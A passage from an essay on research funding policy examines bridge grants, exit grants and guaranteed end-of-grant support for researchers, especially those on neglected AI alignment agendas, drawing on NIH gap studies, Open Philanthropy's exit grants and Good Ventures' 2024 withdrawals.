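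Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Much of the damage may happen early, or even before the money stops. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that a union contract required the lab to warn staff six months ahead if funding wasn't secure. Another described a technician who had already started a new job by the time the grant came through. Bridge funding that arrives two months into a gap may therefore be too late, even if it is large enough.

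Gaps may hurt independent alignment researchers more than the people in the study. Permanent posts protected faculty, while an independent researcher has neither a post nor a second grant. In other respects the comparison is weaker. An alignment researcher with technical skills might leave for an AI company and earn far more, which would hurt the agenda but not the researcher. Someone who has already turned down such jobs may also be more willing than a laboratory technician to live on savings.

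### Do bridge awards work?

Tham and colleagues show that funding gaps do harm, but they didn't test whether bridge awards prevent it. The laboratory heads they interviewed said university bridge awards were usually too small to keep staff. A grants administrator explained that universities were more willing to pay for one-time purchases such as equipment than for salaries.

Yet the amounts needed aren't enormous. A year before its R01 expired, the median laboratory with a single R01 was spending about $13,900 a month of its grant money on staff. At that rate, staff pay over an 88-day gap would come to about $40,000, which a $50,000 bridge grant would cover if the money came in time and the laboratory could spend it on salaries.

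Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston gave awards of about that size to researchers who had narrowly missed an R01. Between 2010 and 2017, it made 93 awards from 142 applications and spent $4.5 million. The hospital kept good records of its spending, but Swaminathan and colleagues, who reviewed its research funding, couldn't measure the return on its internal grants. Recipients had supplied too little reliable information about what happened afterwards, and a few extreme cases distorted the results.

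The American Society of Hematology reports more encouraging results from its bridge grants, which had supported 180 projects by 2025 at a total cost of $27 million, or $150,000 each. According to the society, a 2018 evaluation found that 70 percent of recipients went on to get an R01 grant from the NIH, compared with about a third of all scientists who submitted revised R01 applications. All the recipients had stayed in science except one, who had retired.

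That gap of more than 35 percentage points probably overstates the effect of the money. People good enough to win a bridge grant from the society were presumably more likely than average to win an R01 anyway. They could also keep applying for years, whereas the comparison figure seems to describe the success of revised applications in general. Several recipients said the award had been a lifesaver or had encouraged them to keep applying, which is plausible but doesn't show how many would otherwise have quit.

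The society could learn more by holding a lottery among applicants just below its usual cutoff. If half of those without a bridge grant would get an R01, compared with 70 percent of those with one, the lottery would need about 93 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The society funded 180 projects without a lottery, so a trial of this size is feasible in hematology, but not in agent foundations, where the whole field may have only a few dozen people.

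Demand for bridge funding in American science has since grown. In August 2025, the American Society of Hematology (2025) gave one-year grants to 25 investigators threatened by federal cuts, five times as many as in previous years. Delays have continued even after Congress increased the NIH's budget. Fierce Biotech's *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants* reports that a former NIH institute director counted 1,189 awards by mid-March of the fiscal year, compared with 2,322 by the same point a year earlier.

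### When should a bridge end?

Some work should stop when its grant runs out. A bridge can postpone that decision, and the researcher may lose several more months before looking for another job. This is a serious objection for neglected agendas, because their next grant is often very uncertain. The results from interrupted R01s also call for caution, because Tham and colleagues studied only grants that the NIH eventually renewed, and only about 20 percent of renewal applications succeed in a given year. A funder that bridged every applicant would mostly be paying for projects that the NIH was about to turn down.

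The value of a bridge grant depends on how likely the recipient is to get their next grant. Suppose a bridge grant covers four months at $8,000 a month, or $32,000 in total. If half the recipients get their next grant, and 30 percent of those would otherwise have left the field for good, 100 bridge grants keep 15 people in the field. Each of those 15 costs the funder about $213,000, or a little over two years of their salary. That may be a good price for keeping someone who took years to learn an obscure body of theory, especially since the funder also gets four months of research from every recipient. If only 20 percent get their next grant, the cost rises to about $533,000 per person and the case for bridge funding is much weaker.

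A fixed term, such as four months, limits what the funder can lose, because the money stops whether or not the next funder has decided. The funder should also require a pending application with an expected decision date, so that there is possible funding to bridge to. If every likely funder has already said no, the researcher needs help closing the project or finding other work, which an exit grant is meant to provide.

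The limit does little if the researcher can ask for another bridge. Three four-month bridges in a row would provide a year of salary without anyone seriously assessing the work. Allowing only one bridge prevents this and gives the researcher a clear date by which to start applying for jobs.

But a strict one-time rule can be unfair when the main funder causes the delay. Federal cuts and delays have affected good and bad projects alike, and the American Society of Hematology now lets former recipients apply again, according to AJMC's *Amid NIH Cuts, ASH Expands Eligibility for Midcareer Research Awards*. A better rule might allow one bridge grant for each pending decision, with an extension only if the main funder misses its own deadline. Someone whose application to the main funder fails would then get no second bridge grant.

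The main funder could remove many gaps without a separate bridge program. It could decide on renewals several months before a grant ends, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI, or promise to keep paying the old monthly amount until it decides. At $8,000 a month, a two-month delay would cost the funder $16,000, which is trivial for a large foundation but could determine whether a lone researcher stays. The promise would also give the funder a small reason to decide on time. The promise wouldn't have helped the Future Fund's grantees, who needed another funder because the Future Fund's money disappeared when FTX collapsed.

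## Exit grants and promises of support when funding ends

Exit support is for people who have no next grant to wait for. What it has to cover depends on who is leaving.

An organization that wants to continue its work after a funder leaves needs time to find other donors. Finding other donors doesn't help a researcher who has concluded that an agenda has failed. That researcher needs a few months' pay to write up the results and find another job.

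Losing a funder without notice can hurt even an organization that is doing well. Knowledge Futures, a nonprofit that provides publishing software for researchers, had been meeting its revenue targets when a critical funder unexpectedly withdrew. In *Not Enough* (2025), it announced that it would close one version of its publishing platform and pause its hosted service.

Winding down a project also takes work. *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* reports that the person running QURI, which makes forecasting and estimation software, was leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. QURI planned to keep three tools running, with hosting and security updates, and to formally close two that no longer worked. A theorist has less to maintain, but other people can't use half-finished proofs or avoid a failed approach unless the theorist writes them up. Candid Learning for Funders' *A Typology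 of Transition Grants* describes a large foundation that paid some departing grantees for such work, including sharing their findings, doing follow-up research and planning how to carry on what they had learned.

Funders usually decide on an exit grant after they have decided to leave, which is too late to affect whether anyone joined the agenda. A guarantee made at the start can affect that decision, so the two-year phase-out that HHMI promises its investigators is more useful to them than an unexpected grant of the same size would be.

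### Open Philanthropy's exit grants

Open Philanthropy gave exit grants to several organizations outside AI safety, and called them that.

| Recipient | Earlier support | Exit money | Time it was meant to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaitList Zero | $250,000 in two grants | $100,000 | About 18 months |
| Future of Research | $300,000 over two years | $150,000 | Not stated |
| Precision Development | Recommended by GiveWell as a "standout charity" | $100,000 | Not stated |
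| Just Impact | More than $130 million in grants by the same team | About $50 million | 3.5 years |

WaitList Zero campaigns for more people to donate kidneys while alive. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation in August 2017, WaitList Zero had spent much of that year on a bill to make New York State cover organ donors' costs, and the bill had come close to passing but failed. In January 2018, Open Philanthropy gave the group enough money to operate for about 18 more months while it looked for other funders.

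Those 18 months would have ended around July 2019, the month President Trump issued an executive order on kidney care. Open Philanthropy credited WaitList Zero with a "surprising advocacy breakthrough" and gave it another $350,000 over two years. The New York bill passed unanimously in 2022. Mellins (2025) reported in *Health Department Launches First-in-the-Nation Program to Boost Organ Donations* that the state began reimbursing donors up to $14,000 each in October 2025, and that supporters think this could save about 100 lives a year. Josh Morrison, who co-founded WaitList Zero, told Mellins that after 2018 he hadn't expected the bill to pass. The group is still campaigning for two federal bills.

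Open Philanthropy's decision to leave therefore looks premature, and the $100,000 may have preserved an organization it soon wanted to fund again, though WaitList Zero might have survived on other donations. This case is also one success among a handful of exit grants.

Future of Research, which worked to improve how science is organized, did less well. Open Philanthropy explained that it had focused less on science policy than it expected and couldn't properly evaluate the group's work. A funder could easily end up in the same position with a neglected alignment agenda after the one staff member who understands it leaves.

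Good Ventures' *Future of Research* dates the exit grant to July 2017. In the year to June 2018, the group spent about $149,000 and took in about $157,000, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Research*. If that income included the exit grant, everyone else gave only about $7,000. The group ended the year with about a year's spending in reserve, so the grant gave it more time, but other donors hadn't yet replaced Open Philanthropy. The group's executive director's term ended in 2019, according to Future of Research's *Board Alumni*.

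In a much larger case, Open Philanthropy turned its own criminal justice program into an independent organization, Just Impact. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* (Robinson and Berger, 2021) explained that the program had done well but that global health charities could do more good with the money. Open Philanthropy promised Just Impact about $50 million over three and a half years and said more might follow. That came to about $14 million a year, or two-thirds of the program's previous annual average. Five other donors committed another $39 million at the launch, according to *With More Donors on Board…* (2021).

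A generous exit means the funder keeps paying for work it no longer considers the best use of its money. *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* points out that Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants rose sharply in the months after it explained publicly in 2019 why it preferred global health. Those grants included $10 million for a single organization. The $50 million came on top of them.

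Robinson and Berger called the Just Impact spin-off an experiment, and thought Open Philanthropy might one day routinely start programs and then make them independent. A funder could do the same with an alignment agenda, but Just Impact had an experienced team and other donors who already took its advice, and a two-person theory group has neither.

### The 2024 withdrawals

In June 2024, Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Its leaders had taken on more areas than they had time to engage with. It had already told the grantees immediately affected, and it said the decision didn't reflect the value of their work.

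Good Ventures didn't say how much notice grantees had received or whether they would get exit grants. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, apologized to grantees for the "negative surprise" and for not having anticipated it better. One commenter asked about the timetable and compared the situation to mass layoffs. The commenter argued that American employers have to give more notice of mass layoffs because many people will be looking for the same jobs at once. When a funder leaves a small area, its grantees likewise all start looking for the same few donors. Neither Berger nor Dustin Moskovitz appears to have answered the commenter's question in that thread.

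Neither organization published a full list of the areas. Commenters named wild animal welfare, the welfare of farmed shrimp and insects, and research on whether AI systems could matter morally. Some pointed out that other donors couldn't fill gaps they didn't know about. Berger invited donors interested in AI systems' moral status to get in touch, but didn't do the same for the animal work. Moskovitz said he was deliberately being less open because each extra detail gave people more to argue with him about.

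Other funders replaced only part of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had relied heavily on Good Ventures for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. A post in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures…*, written a few months after the announcement, reported that The Navigation Fund had agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. Its other work on these animals had no secure funding. It had raised some money for research on AI sentience but had no long-term commitments for it.

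Most of these areas are not alignment research, but the way they lost funding is relevant to it. Their funder decided that it could no longer give them enough attention. The grantees hadn't failed a review, and good work would not have prevented the decision.

In October 2025, about 16 months after the announcement, Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on AI systems' moral status. It would also consider a wider range of AI policy work from the political right, and a few smaller areas, case by case. A researcher on AI sentience given a one-year exit grant in June 2024 would have run out of money about four months before this reversal. Eighteen months of support, the length WaitList Zero had, would have lasted until after it.

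### How other foundations leave

Foundations in other fields have thought about exits more systematically. In a March 2026 interview with Grantmakers In Health, three foundation staff discussed the framework for responsible exits they had published in The Foundation Review. Their main advice is to think about the exit before starting to fund an area, and to tell grantees how long support is likely to last. The California Health Care Foundation, for example, sometimes tells grantees that it will support an area for only five to ten years.

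The Skillman Foundation in Detroit left one of its funding areas over three years, reducing support in steps. It gave more to the small organizations that would be hit hardest, and added separate money for fundraising and planning. Skillman kept that money separate because nonprofits under pressure tend to spend everything on the people they serve and nothing on their own survival.

A gradual reduction can cost the same as a shorter extension at full funding. Suppose a funder gives a group $300,000 a year. Paying 75, 50 and then 25 percent of that over the next three years costs $450,000, the same as 18 more months at the full rate. The longer schedule gives a large organization more time to find donors. But a group of two can't easily lose a quarter of its staff in the first year, so it would probably do better with 18 months at the full rate.

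The MacArthur Foundation sorted its grantees into four groups when it planned its exits, according to *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*. It could end support for grantees that wouldn't face "catastrophic disruption", probably those with early-stage work or grants for specific projects. A lone alignment researcher often has that kind of grant, but it may pay their whole salary. A funder should therefore consider how much the recipient depends on the grant, as well as its type.

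The evidence for these practices is weak. Jaime Vazquez, one of the three, said that foundations rarely measure what happened in the years after they left. A grantee had told him that the Omidyar Network's exit, which included early communication and generous final grants, was among the better ones it had seen. But Vazquez worked for Omidyar, and a grantee has good reason to be polite to a foundation that might help it again. Skillman has commissioned an outside evaluation, which should be more informative.

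### Should researchers believe a promise?

After the 2024 withdrawals, Oliver Habryka advised people considering a move into AI safety to heavily discount anything Open Philanthropy's staff told them about future grants or an exit grant. He thought this advice applied to many other funders too, but that people were especially likely to trust Open Philanthropy too much. He suggested negotiating for two or three years of funding, or finding a second funder to cover another year or two, before making a big career change.

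Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and had lost this funding, so he had both direct experience of how the funder treated grantees and a grievance. In the discussion of the withdrawals, he wrote that Open Philanthropy had kept an earlier request waiting for six months, then refused to pay for anything except LessWrong. He also understood from the 2024 decision that Lightcone could no longer get any grants from Open Philanthropy.

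People disputed Habryka's broader claim that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work even slightly right of center. One commenter replied only "This is false," and Habryka objected that this gave him no evidence to respond to. Another pointed to Open Philanthropy's grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and to a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union in 2021. The 2021 grant doesn't settle the matter because it came before the withdrawals. Berger said in 2025 that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work. This implies that the range had been narrower before, so Habryka was probably at least partly right.

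Some of Habryka's other judgments haven't held up as well. He guessed that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, but Redwood's Buck Shlegeris rejected this. Habryka also thought that most of the people who had shaped the field couldn't get it, including Garrabrant and Demski. He may have been right in 2024, but Garrabrant and Demski now work at Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds, and Moskovitz has since given $10 million to MIRI.

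Moskovitz said that every area took some of his energy even when the sums were small, because he felt responsible for what his money did and people expected him to defend it. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Local people blamed Moskovitz, even though the grant was for unrelated work and he hadn't voted for the man. He objected when commenters reduced these concerns to public relations, and said that attention, stress and political influence were also limited. He would have preferred a donor who felt strongly about insect welfare to take over that area.

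Moskovitz admitted that he hadn't foreseen the problem while his giving was expanding. That supports Habryka's narrower point about promises, even if everyone at Open Philanthropy was honest. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the 2024 decision, so a grantmaker could sincerely expect to renew a grant and be wrong. A signed grant is safer than an expected renewal, as MIRI's 2020 grant showed.

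The funder has since become somewhat less dependent on one family's views. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a major change in direction as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. The funder now has more outside donors, so its staff can recommend a project to one of them if Good Ventures doesn't want it. But Good Ventures is still the funder's main source of money, and neither Berger's apology nor the 2025 reversal came with a promise to handle the next exit differently.

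No alignment funder appears to publicly guarantee exit support when it makes a grant. SFF and Longview Philanthropy decide each renewal from scratch, and Coefficient Giving's career grants are one-off by default. A funder may have privately agreed to provide exit support, but a researcher deciding whether to join an agenda can't rely on that.

### What a guarantee would cost

Suppose a funder promises a researcher six months' pay at $10,000 a month if it doesn't renew their grant. If the chance of non-renewal is 40 percent, the promise costs 0.4 × $60,000, or $24,000, on average.

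| Chance of non-renewal | Three months' pay | Six months' pay | Twelve months' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| 40% | $12,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 |
| 60% | $18,000 | $36,000 | $72,000 |

A two-year grant at the same monthly rate costs $240,000, so the six-month promise adds 10 percent. If the funder spent that $24,000 on a longer grant instead, each researcher would get only 2.4 more months, and 60 percent of them wouldn't need the extra time because the funder would renew their grants. The promise costs the same and gives six months to the researchers who need it.

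The extra cost is lower for a funder that already gives some exit grants. If it would have paid half of these people anyway, promising to pay all of them adds an average of $12,000 per person. The promise also lets the half it would have paid anyway know about the money in advance.

The funder must also be able to pay when many grants end together. With 20 such researchers, it should expect to pay eight, or $480,000 in total. If renewal decisions are independent, a reserve of $720,000, enough for 12 people, would cover the payments about 98 percent of the time. But the decisions aren't independent when a funder leaves a whole area, as Good Ventures did in 2024. All 20 would then need the money at once, which would require $1.2 million.

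A reserve that covers only the average case would therefore run short when researchers most need it. The full $1.2 million is still small for either main funder, at about 3.5 percent of what SFF recommended in 2025 and about 0.1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. On average, the funder would get 60 percent of it back.

### Making the promise credible

A researcher has good reason to doubt an informal guarantee, since the funder would have to honor it just after losing interest in the work. A written contract helps, as long as it defines non-renewal. Otherwise the funder could offer a token renewal of a few thousand dollars and owe nothing. The contract could count any offer below, say, 80 percent of the old monthly amount as non-renewal, and set a deadline for the funder's decision.

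A promise of exit funding should also say who gets the money. When MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, Demski was out of a job and looking for funding within weeks. A guarantee from Open Philanthropy to MIRI wouldn't have helped him, because MIRI had made the decision and would have received the payment. To protect people working on a neglected agenda, the funder would have to promise the money to the researchers themselves and pay it even if their employer closes the team.

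A researcher with no income would still find it hard to enforce a contract, especially against a funder they may want money from later. The funder can avoid this by giving the $60,000 to a third party at the start. Independent researchers often need a charity to receive their grants anyway, and that charity could keep the exit money in a separate account. If the funder renews the grant, the charity returns the money or keeps it as the guarantee for the next term. If the funder hasn't renewed by the agreed date, the charity pays the researcher without asking anyone's permission.

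This protects the researcher if the funder changes its mind. It is less reliable if the funder goes bankrupt, because creditors may try to reclaim the money, as the Future Fund's grantees feared.

Some funders may dislike an arrangement they can't cancel. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent organization and let it fund the unusual work. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had convinced him that critics would still hold him responsible for the grants. A donor who leaves an area because of what people there say or do may also worry about being held responsible for paying them for six more months. But an exit payment is easier to defend than an open-ended endowment, because it has a fixed size and a clear end, and because paying someone to write up their results and look for work is only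 a weak endorsement.

### Does it reward giving up?

Paying people when their grants end could encourage them to work less hard or quit too soon. Manso's model includes the same risk when employers pay workers who fail early.

How much a guarantee weakens the financial incentive to work hard for renewal depends on what a researcher loses when a grant ends. Suppose a researcher earns $10,000 a month and would need six months to find another job at the same pay. Without a guarantee, losing the grant costs the researcher $60,000. If hard work raises the chance of renewal from 30 to 60 percent, it saves the researcher an expected $18,000. A guarantee of three months' pay halves that to $9,000, and a guarantee of six months' pay reduces it to zero.

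The worry is justified if money is what keeps researchers working. It probably isn't the main motive for most people on neglected agendas, who could often earn more elsewhere and want to continue the research. A cautious funder could still promise three or four months of support instead of six, which leaves researchers some financial reason to seek renewal, and require a written account of what they tried. Funders can usually tell whether someone spent two years working on a theory of agency, even if they can't judge whether the theory is any good.

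The lack of an exit payment creates a different bad incentive. A researcher with no savings who privately decides that the agenda has failed still has a strong reason to apply for a renewal and sound optimistic. MIRI's leaders had years of funding in hand in 2020, which made it easier for them to say that their main project had largely failed.

A funder could also offer the exit payment to people who choose to stop. A renewal costs $240,000 and an exit payment costs $60,000, so the offer pays for itself if at least one in four of the people who accept would otherwise have applied for a renewal and won it. The other three might have stopped anyway, but the funder would still get their write-ups, which it might not otherwise have seen.

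That calculation assumes that everyone who stops is right to stop. On a slow agenda, a discouraged researcher might take the payment a year before the work would have shown promise. The risk seems modest, because a researcher who still believes in the agenda would have to give up the chance of two more years of funding to take six months' pay. It would be larger for a researcher who expects the funder to reject them however good the work is. The funder can reduce the risk by paying the same amount to people whose applications fail as to people who never apply, so that nobody has to give up early to get the money.
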